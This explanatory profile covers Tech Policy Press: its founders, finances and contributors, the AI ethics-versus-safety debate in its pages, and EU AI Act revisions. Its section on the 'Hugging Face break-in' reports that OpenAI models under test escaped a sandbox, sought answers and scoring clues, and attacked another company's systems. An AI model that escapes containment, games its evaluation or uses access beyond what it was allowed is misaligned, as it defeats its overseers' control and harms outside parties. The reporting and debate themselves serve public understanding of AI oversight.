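# Tech Policy Press: a nonprofit publication on technology, democracy and AI policy

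## Who runs, funds and writes for Tech Policy Press

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. It covers subjects including social media, surveillance and elections, and AI has become one of the main ones. It publishes news, analysis, opinion, a weekly newsletter and a podcast. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with the technology entrepreneur Bryan Jones. Most of its articles come from people outside its small staff, such as academics, lawyers, campaigners and freelance journalists.

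Five terms recur in its coverage of AI. *AI ethics* means research and advocacy centred on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. *AI safety* means research and advocacy centred on preventing increasingly capable AI systems from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though people disagree on the definition. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

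### From Protego Press to Tech Policy Press

Tech Policy Press is legally still Protego Press, a Texas charity. The charity's 2023 tax return, available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, gives 19 February 2019 as the start of its first accounting year. Hendrix and Jones launched the publication under its present name in 2020. According to Tech Policy Press, its early money came mainly from the two founders and from small individual donations. The tax return records no activity before 2022, although the site was carrying articles in 2021, so presumably the founders covered its costs some other way.

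Hendrix came from the business side of journalism. He spent more than a decade at The Economist, where his jobs included vice president for business development and innovation, and then ran NYC Media Lab, which connected media companies with New York universities. At the lab he worked with faculty from five universities on a course called "Tech, Media & Democracy". The course showed him what he wanted to do next, according to a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers. Just Security's contributor profile, *Justin Hendrix*, also lists teaching posts at New York University and Cornell Tech. Jones, the chairman, started out as a corporate lawyer and later founded Collider Media, which built a data platform for mobile advertising. He therefore has direct experience of the data collection business, which is a major concern of the publication. He also teaches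 a law course on propaganda and chairs Stand Up Republic, a group that campaigns for government reform, according to the Strauss Center's *Bryan Jones*.

Output has grown steadily. Tech Policy Press published more than 300 pieces by 100 authors in its first year, according to the Digital Content Next biography. Its tax returns report more than 500 articles and podcasts in 2023 and more than 800 in 2024. *Top 30 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2025* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reports over 1,100 posts for 2025, but that count includes transcripts and trackers, so it may be broader than the earlier ones.

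Revenue rose from $393,207 in 2022 to $500,345 in 2023, then nearly tripled to $1,440,636 in 2024, the latest year for which Siviq has a return. In 2024 the organisation spent $838,516 and had four employees. Its finances probably improved less than the rise in revenue suggests. Funds that donors had restricted to particular purposes or periods grew by $702,646, more than the year's surplus of $602,120, and at the end of the year $350,000 of its assets was money funders had promised but not yet paid. The reserves that Hendrix and his board could spend freely fell over the year from $281,842 to $181,316, enough to cover less than three months at the 2024 rate of spending.

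### Editors, fellows and unpaid contributors

The current masthead lists seven people, with Hendrix at the top. Solana Larsen is managing editor, and her appointment was announced in August 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*). She had edited Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* and, before that, managed Global Voices, an international network that reports on citizen media. Ramsha Jahangir, a Pakistani journalist who has reported on surveillance and disinformation, is deputy editor. Ashley Faler, the assistant editor, joined in March 2026 from a career in government communications (Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow*). Dean Jackson, Amber Sinha and Mark Scott are contributing editors. Ben Lennett and Cristiano Lima-Strong, who held senior editorial posts in 2025, are no longer listed.

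Jones chairs the five-member board. The other members are the technology investor John Borthwick, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta, Desmond Patton of the University of Pennsylvania and Courtney Radsch, who works on media freedom. They are unpaid and serve about an hour a week, according to the tax return's estimate. The board sets Hendrix's pay, which was $161,083 in 2024, including benefits.

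Several of the editors are former fellows of the publication's fellowship programme, which began in 2023. Hendrix picked seven fellows for the first cohort from close to 900 applicants, with money from Reset, which funds work on technology and democracy (Hendrix, 2023, *Announcing the Inaugural Tech Policy Press Fellowship Cohort*). Three of them, Jahangir, Jackson and Sinha, joined the masthead in January 2025, when the publication also introduced nine new fellows (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*). The 2026 fellowship received more than 2,200 applications for ten places (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*).

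A fellow works part-time for a year and contributes at least one piece of reporting or analysis a month. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Call for Applications* that the 2027 fellows will each receive $10,000 and that there have been 25 fellows from 11 countries so far, though the three announcements name 26. The ten fellows for 2026 include Varsha Bansal, who investigates how AI companies affect workers; Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington; and Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies border technology. Several of the ten work on AI, mostly on AI ethics, and none of their biographies mentions AI safety research.

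Tech Policy Press also has smaller fellowships. It shares a UK reporting fellow with openDemocracy, a British news site. In *McCourt School and nonprofit media venture partner on new fellowship program*, the McCourt School of Public Policy introduced three Georgetown students who would summarise laws and lawsuits for the publication.

Other contributors are unpaid. Under Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines*, they submit finished drafts, usually of 800 to 1,500 words, and the editors decide what to run. The guidelines distinguish *Analysis*, which explains a policy debate with evidence, from *Perspective*, which is for opinion pieces about what should or should not happen. The editors generally give priority to analysis and other pieces tied to the news. Contributors must disclose relevant affiliations and funding, as well as any use of generative AI, and the editors refuse articles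 that AI tools wrote substantially or completely. The organisation says that the views in an article are the author's, not its own or those of its board or masthead.

Tech Policy Press aimed early on to publish lesser-known writers. In August 2021, Hendrix (2021) announced in *The Aspen Tech Policy Hub Announces Partnership with Tech Policy Press* that trainees from the Hub, a programme that teaches technologists how policy works, would write for the site every month. The series, called "New Voices", started in September. In *‘New Voices’ Necessary to Drive Fresh Thinking on Tech Policy*, Hendrix and Cooper (2021) complained that the same experts, usually white and male, dominated coverage of technology, and that many had held fixed positions for years.

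An unpaid model may not serve this aim well. Writing for free is easiest for people whose employers already pay them for that sort of work, so the arrangement probably favours staff at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups over the newcomers Hendrix and Cooper had in mind. The fellowship stipends partly correct for this, but only for about ten people a year.

### The podcast

Hendrix also hosts the podcast, which comes out weekly and sometimes more often. It began in 2021 as *The Sunday Show*, according to its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory, and it still used that name in 2024. Hendrix usually interviews one or two guests, and the site often publishes a lightly edited transcript with the audio. Guests tend to be researchers, lawyers, advocates, officials or authors who have just published something or taken part in an event. In one 2024 episode, on Tech Policy Press'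 *The Sunday Show* feed, Hendrix spoke to the civil rights lawyer David Brody the day after Brody testified to a congressional subcommittee about privacy. Hendrix was still hosting in August 2026, when *'Technology Freedom Cooperative' To Build Infrastructure for Human Rights and Justice Groups* (Hendrix, 2026) featured his interview with two members of a new coalition that helps nonprofits depend less on big technology companies.

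PodcastAI's listing for *The Sunday Show* includes two episodes on AI from March 2025. The first, "Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?", runs 43 minutes. The second, released a week later, is a half-hour conversation about AI and democracy with Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology at the Institute for Advanced Study. Other episodes stay closer to the news. In one listed by the podcast app Metacast, Hendrix and Lima-Strong discussed a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

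Fellows sometimes host the podcast. Anika Collier Navaroli, a lawyer and former Twitter policy official, made a ten-part series in 2025 in which she asked people in the field how they felt about their work. Hendrix admitted that he had seldom asked guests that question. In the last episode, Navaroli and Hendrix (2025, *Through to Thriving*) replayed a clip of Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru argued that technology has no natural course of development and that what gets built depends on whose vision gets funded. Hendrix told listeners that another guest, Desmond Patton, sits on the publication's board.

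### Funders and independence

Foundations pay for most of this. Two of them publish what they gave. MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* page lists $300,000 over two years from 2024 and $600,000 over three years from 2026. Both grants cover general operations, and the foundation ties the second to the growth of the organisation's work on AI. The Ford Foundation approved $150,000 in July 2024 for general support until August 2026. Tech Policy Press names its institutional funders year by year, without amounts:

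| Year | Funders |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on encrypted messaging apps), Knight Foundation, Emerson Collective (a fellowship for Hendrix) |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, DuckDuckGo |
| 2025 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, DuckDuckGo |

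DuckDuckGo is the only technology company on the list. It runs a search engine that competes with Google, so it has an interest in some of the policies the site covers. Tech Policy Press describes the money as a charitable donation and rules out business sponsorship on its donations page, *Help us build a pro-democracy movement for tech and tech policy*.

Tech Policy Press's tax returns give a rough idea of how much it depends on a few large donors. Many US charities have to show that at least a third of their support is "public", a calculation that leaves out whatever any one private donor gave above 2 per cent of the total. In the 2023 return, public support was $71,565 out of $893,552 over two years, or about 8 per cent. That broke no rule, because the test does not apply to a charity in its first five years. By 2024 the figure was 41.7 per cent. Even then, one grant may have supplied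 nearly two-fifths of the year's revenue. Impala's *Protego Press*, an automated profile in a grants database, puts the largest grant of 2024 above $550,000 and lists Reset.tech, MacArthur and Knight as that year's grantmakers. MacArthur's own figure of $300,000 is too small to match, so Reset.tech or Knight is the likelier source.

The organisation also says on its donations page that its public filings list every donor above $5,000. However, the copies of the returns on Siviq have "RESTRICTED" in place of the names and amounts. This is normal, since US law lets most charities keep donors' names out of the public version. The yearly list of funders is therefore the better disclosure, even though it doesn't give amounts.

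Tech Policy Press states that it keeps full authority over what it publishes and that donor support plays no part in editorial judgements. It also acknowledges that it occasionally runs articles by people whose organisations share its funders, which is more candid than many small publications are. But this is a general notice, and readers have to work out which articles it applies to. The conflict-of-interest rule only partly helps, because it concerns an author's ties to the subject of the article, and a writer may not think to mention a foundation that also funds the publication. Foundations that support both the publication and the advocacy groups that write for it are more likely to influence which questions get attention than to interfere with drafts.

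There is little outside assessment to compare with these assurances, and what exists concerns bookkeeping. The organisation passed four of five accountability checks in Charity Navigator's *Protego Press* rating, including one for financial statements. It failed the fifth because it does not post its tax return on its website, though it supplies the return on request.

### The editorial line

The organisation says it seeks to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". This goes further than Hendrix's 2021 description of a venture meant to provoke new ideas and debate, a formula the contributor guidelines still use. Unlike a forum for debate, a movement can't be neutral about who wins, but a commitment to democracy leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what democracy requires of AI policy.

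Six areas of concern follow from the mission: concentration of power, the economy, ethics, geopolitics, racism and oppression, and elections. Concentration of power comes first both on the organisation's main page and in the guidelines, and neither list includes AI. When Hendrix and Cooper set out the field's problems in 2021, they mentioned AI only near the end, among future challenges.

Readers' choices in 2025 look rather different. Of the 30 most-read pieces, 13 have AI, AGI or OpenAI in the title. Political power is nearly as prominent, with nine titles naming Donald Trump, a technology billionaire (Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg) or DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and two more referring to a coup or an autocratic future. Two pieces belong to both groups, so AI and political power together account for 22 of the 30. The other eight cover subjects such as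 the health effects of data centres, child predators on Facebook and facial recognition. The stated priority therefore does match what people read, and they have often read about it in pieces on AI. The most popular piece was "Anatomy of an AI Coup", by Eryk Salvaggio, who was a fellow that year.

Counting titles is a crude way to judge editorial selection because the list measures readership, and the editors warned that traffic is only one measure of a piece's value. Thirty articles out of more than 1,100 posts can't show what the staff accepted or turned down, and a piece on Musk may have drawn readers simply because he was in the news. The list is still informative about authorship. Outside writers wrote 23 of the 30 articles, Salvaggio wrote three and staff wrote four.

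The editors' invitations are better evidence of selection. In March 2025, Hendrix (2025) asked in *Call for Contributions* for articles on "the coming age of tech trillionaires" and the challenge they pose to democracy, so the premise was set before anyone submitted an article. Three months later, Jahangir, Jackson and Hendrix (2025) put questions to twelve experts for *Reflections at the Edge of Democracy and Tech*. The experts came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for an AI company. In their introduction, the editors referred to "a powerful tech oligarchy", and they published the piece as Analysis rather than Perspective. One of the twelve, the law professor Anupam Chander, disagreed in part, arguing that the technology companies that courted Trump were not his allies but were submitting to him out of fear.

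## The dispute over AI safety in its pages

Contributors to Tech Policy Press have argued since 2023 over whether AI safety is a good basis for policy. Early articles by critics of AI safety were mostly about language and political power. The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since then the publication has carried both a call to regulate how companies develop AI and new attacks on the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

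### The critics' case

Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to the word "safety". In a speech timed to coincide with the UK's AI summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly, to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, called this smart politics but thought it would narrow the range of solutions. He bases his argument on *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. The Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence", by which it meant white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence legitimate, so reformers ended up modernising the police instead of challenging what the police did. Chen expects the same with AI,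 where people who object to mass data collection or the declining power of workers may be able to demand only routine audits and risk assessments.

The analogy shows how a word can narrow a debate, but not that it necessarily does. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before Harris spoke, covered harms in housing, work and education as well as frontier models. Chen acknowledges that many groups applauded it. But standards and reporting requirements leave the business model unchanged, as he argued.

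Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make a similar complaint about a different term. Alex Hanna is director of research at Timnit Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the test at $100 billion in profit. In their view the vagueness is useful to the industry. It lets executives present a program that predicts words as a future solution to homelessness or climate change, and it helps justify public spending and limits on regulation. Some of the researchers who want the field to drop AGI as its goal had made their own case three months earlier on the podcast, in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

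This is a good reason to distrust an investor who promises AGI within a presidential term, but we can't infer much from it about how dangerous AI will become. A model that can break into computer systems is a problem whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

The philosopher Émile Torres criticizes the beliefs behind the project. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *terminal* extinction, in which our species dies out, from *final* extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who wants digital minds to replace us can therefore claim to oppose "human extinction" while meaning only the final kind. Torres calls this position pro-extinctionism and says it is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Torres's examples include Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution,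 and a San Francisco symposium on AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity.

The distinction is useful because it gives readers a question to ask anyone who says they want to save humanity. The claim about the mainstream is weaker, because a handful of quotations and one symposium can't show how many people in the industry agree. Torres also counts the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists, based on a remark about what he would do if sacrificing humanity were the only way to bring about caring superintelligences. Hanna and Bender describe Yudkowsky as fearing that we'll build superintelligence too quickly to control it. Torres and Gebru have elsewhere grouped several such beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL, in which the T stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the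 label is informative at all.

Eryk Salvaggio, the 2025 fellow who wrote that year's most-read piece, is more generous about motives. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a service of someone else's religion, but he insists that the people there are well-meaning experts and not frauds. He worries that officials who hear that AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability may conclude that today's systems are already robust enough for jobs they can't do reliably. He argues that talk of scheming machines also makes it easier to forget that companies choose the goals and carry the biases into the product. He adds that because policy people want to seem above politics, they discuss how to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid asking how AI companies might control it.

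Salvaggio's argument seems the strongest of these, because it would hold even if the safety researchers were right about the future. People can trust a system too much now, whether or not later systems turn out to be dangerous.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, looked for answers and for clues to how the test was scored, and attacked Hugging Face in the process. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

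Hendrix covered the essay in his Sunday newsletter the next day. Hendrix (2026) reported in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. *Aligning* a model means getting it to do what its developers intend. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. He also called for democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

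Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also supported slowing down, but told the companies to stop pretending that they needed permission or a suspension of antitrust law. Hendrix left the question in his title open. He wrote of executives "expressing their vivid imaginations", which suggests some distance from their forecasts, but he took seriously the damage that unconstrained products were already doing. At a panel he had moderated that week on what governments should do, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warned against settling for "checkbox certification" in place of real oversight. Chen had feared something similar three years before.

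Paul Barrett was blunter. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), he calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and delays government oversight. The executives ask for national or even global rules, which would take years, although each company could impose stricter testing on itself now. If Amodei thinks AI is advancing too fast, Barrett writes, he should slow down his own company. Hendrix, the publication's editor, has shared part of this view. In a 2023 report on generative AI for New York University's Stern School of Business, he and Barrett argued that the way to address extreme fears was to set up guardrails against dangers people already faced, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud.

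Barrett's account of motive doesn't fit everyone. Coxon gave up his job, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Statements like his are unlikely to reassure customers. Evidence that an executive is self-interested also doesn't rule out that they are sincere.

Three weeks later the site published an answer to the claim that companies could act alone. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies carry on because one that slows down while a rival races ahead may lose permanently. Barrett and his opponents are probably each right about a different problem. OpenAI could have prevented this break-in with better containment and monitoring, whatever its competitors did. But one company's restraint does not stop the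 others from building more capable models.

Mark MacCarthy and David Beier make the fullest case for safety regulation among these contributors. Most AI rules apply when a company releases a product, but the July incident involved models that no outsider could yet use. They argue that alignment is an unsolved technical problem even for simple systems. Better sandboxes might have held these models, but every sandbox has weaknesses, and a sufficiently powerful model that tries to escape may get out of even the best one available. They conclude that policymakers should oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. Yet they too call the press coverage of extinction a distracting "frenzy". Their case for regulation doesn't depend on extinction being likely, which may make it easier for sceptics to accept.

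Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, look at the same incident and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models were *reward hacking*, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner can do this. The models did not "go rogue", they say, because they have no intentions. They hold OpenAI entirely responsible because it trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. The six researchers think the real danger is the rush to build data centres, citing projections that AI will use 3 per cent of the world's energy by 2030 and that fossil fuels will supply most of the additional demand.

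Both articles say that OpenAI's controls were inadequate and that the models pursued a score by unintended means, but they disagree about what this implies for more capable models. Asking whether the models have intentions does little to settle the disagreement, because developers need to contain a system that persistently looks for ways out of confinement whether or not it "wants" anything. Hattiangadi and colleagues can rank the data centres' effect on the climate as a bigger threat than an AI catastrophe only because they put the probability of such a catastrophe near zero.

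None of the contributors in this dispute argues that AI could well cause human extinction by escaping control. Antonina Vykhrest, a fellow at the French Center for AI Safety who used to work on safety at TikTok, comes closest. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) lists loss of control among the risks of AI agents and suspects that today's harms are only the earliest ones, but the article is about what AI companies can learn from social media. The people most worried about extinction appear in these articles only when others quote them, though the site publishes so much that it may well have published someone who goes further than Vykhrest.

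### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

The critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into steps: the talk must increase hype and investment, and the hype must then draw effort away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

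The best direct test is an experiment on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online surveys, run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

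The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones throughout. In the second survey, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that suggested distraction but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the third survey, which was larger and asked each participant about more outcomes.

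So people can evidently worry about both. But reading five headlines is quite different from following months of coverage, and the critics are mainly concerned about legislators, regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as evidence of what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

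The available evidence on institutions comes mostly from 2023, when extinction first became a mainstream topic, and it gives the critics only limited support. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring's burst of extinction coverage, but interest in AI was rising generally, so the increase doesn't show what would have happened without that coverage. At the UK summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers and one was about democracy and rights. Critics therefore have a better case when they say that extinction talk shapes the agenda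 of particular meetings than when they say it deprives other work of money.

### How the sceptics' forecasts have aged

Several of the critics also made claims in 2025 about what AI could do. In March, Salvaggio (2025) questioned why policymakers acted as if AGI were imminent, in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. In June, Hanna and Bender mocked the idea that a program good at predicting words could do science autonomously. In October, Salvaggio called the technology "hopelessly stupid" and attributed many of its apparent improvements to interface design. Nine months later, OpenAI's models were finding and exploiting flaws in real software, which better interface design cannot explain. Salvaggio's description of AI systems as brittle has held up better than his view of their abilities, since a model that attacks another company to do well on a test is unreliable as well as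 capable.

Hattiangadi and colleagues had less excuse, since their article appeared on 4 November 2026. They call the expectation of AGI "baseless" and see no evidence that AI systems might soon work out how to build it. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of eleven weeks inside the company. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

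METR based its central figure on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up.

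The number is a rough estimate. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The direction of the change is harder to dispute than its size. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, whereas Hattiangadi and colleagues rely heavily on possible bottlenecks.

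Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, roughly doubling its earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. In its original securities filing, earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

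Faster research also doesn't prove that AGI will follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that nobody has a precise plan for building it, and there could still be an unforeseen conceptual obstacle. But they conclude from "highly uncertain" forecasts that the probability of disaster must be vanishingly small. That doesn't follow, because without knowing what it takes to build AGI, nobody can be confident that it is far away either.

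### How far the remedies differ

The two sides could support many of the same laws. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, list policies that ought to satisfy both: more AI expertise in government, better methods for measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability for harm. They warn that the feud helps technology lobbyists who would prefer no rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a member of the safety community, makes the same argument.

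Research in the two fields overlaps as well. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with anticipating risks from more capable systems. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work together on shared problems and be explicit about where they disagree. They also warn against accusing the founders of AI safety of malicious intent, which Torres comes close to doing with Yudkowsky.

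The Hugging Face break-in is a reasonable test of the measures on Arnold and Toner's list. Incident tracking would clearly be useful, because the companies are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. Liability should appeal to Hattiangadi and colleagues, who hold OpenAI fully responsible. The value of audits is harder to judge, because METR's team had unusually deep access to Anthropic and the company could still decide how much of the evidence the public saw.

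Chen's objection also applies to much of this list, because audits and disclosure are the kind of administration he feared would replace structural change. Better measurement won't make AI companies collect less data or reduce their power over workers. An audit for biased hiring also does nothing to keep a model inside its sandbox.

Some of the critics might find common ground with the people they criticise on slowing AI development. Hattiangadi and colleagues want to rein in data centre construction, and limits on the race to build more capable models could reduce demand for data centres, depending on what the limits were. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, so a company could comply with his version and keep building.

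## The EU AI Act and international governance

The European Union passed the world's first comprehensive AI law in 2024 and loosened it two years later. Most Tech Policy Press contributors who wrote about the change opposed it, including some who had always thought the law was too weak.

### How the Act works

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and scraping images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A separate chapter requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document the models and summarise their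 training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The rules take effect in stages, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The first eight bans began in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest, including many of the high-risk rules, were due in August 2026.

### What contributors think of it

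In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, Rodelli and Chander (2025) argue that the Act protects people too weakly. Caterina Rodelli works for the digital rights group Access Now, and Sarah Chander directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. They object that police and migration authorities get wide exemptions and that governments can avoid core protections by invoking national security. Predictive policing and risk scores for migrants therefore remain possible. They also cite Austria's use of facial recognition to track climate activists and Hungary's decision to allow it at Pride marches. The Hungarian case may be weaker evidence against the Act's text than they suggest, because the Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions, so enforcement could be the bigger problem there.

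Daniel Leufer, Rodelli's colleague at Access Now, has similar doubts. He thinks that nobody should weigh human rights against companies' interests, and that companies have a reason to play down the risks of their own products. Yet *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus* (Leufer, 2025) defends the duties for high-risk systems as basic practices that many responsible developers already followed. With a common minimum, a company that documents its software properly no longer loses out to one that doesn't. This answers part of the complaint about cost, though a small firm that already follows these practices may still find it expensive to prove that it complies.

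In *The Spillover Effects of EU’s Digital Deregulation Agenda*, contributing editor Amber Sinha (2026) makes a broader defence, arguing that Europe doesn't have to choose between rights and competitiveness, and that trust in its regulation is its most distinctive asset. The article gives no evidence that this trust brings in business. The author's note discloses that Sinha also runs European Digital Rights, a campaign network that opposed loosening the rules.

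The site seems to publish few or no opinion pieces in favour of simplifying the Act, and its readers mostly encounter that position as described by opponents of simplification. The position has many supporters elsewhere. Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce called the Act's language too broad and its obligations unclear, and said compliance was already penalising small businesses. Later the same month, dozens of European startups and investors asked for a pause, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025).

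### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, Ramsha Jahangir, then a senior editor at the site, reported that the Commission was about to propose a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI* (Jahangir, 2025) described leaked drafts that would give companies with high-risk systems another year before they faced duties and fines. The drafts would also change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Hendrix and Lennett listed the report among the site's 30 most-read pieces of the year. The site labelled it News, and it gives the Commission's reasons, but all four people it quotes opposed the plan.

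The Commission published its proposal on 19 November and asked for a delay of up to 16 months. Writing the same day, Leufer disliked the delay but was much more worried about a change the Commission's press release left out.

In the first version of the Act, a system was high-risk if its purpose matched one on a list. During the negotiations, lawmakers added Article 6(3), which let providers avoid the high-risk duties if they decided that their own system posed no significant risk. Providers had to register the exemption in a public database, but the Commission now wanted to drop that requirement. Leufer warned that regulators would then have no way to know which companies had exempted themselves, or why.

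He got part of what he wanted. The final law on the AI half of the package, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps both the exemption and the register, but requires only a shorter entry in the register. Providers must still document their assessment, and national authorities can request it. The public may learn less from a shorter entry, but regulators will still know which providers to contact.

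| Subject | Plans in November 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Delay of up to 16 months | Duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Systems whose providers exempt themselves | No registration | Registration with a shorter entry |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | No penalties until August 2027 (leaked draft) | Providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 |
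| Sexual deepfakes | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

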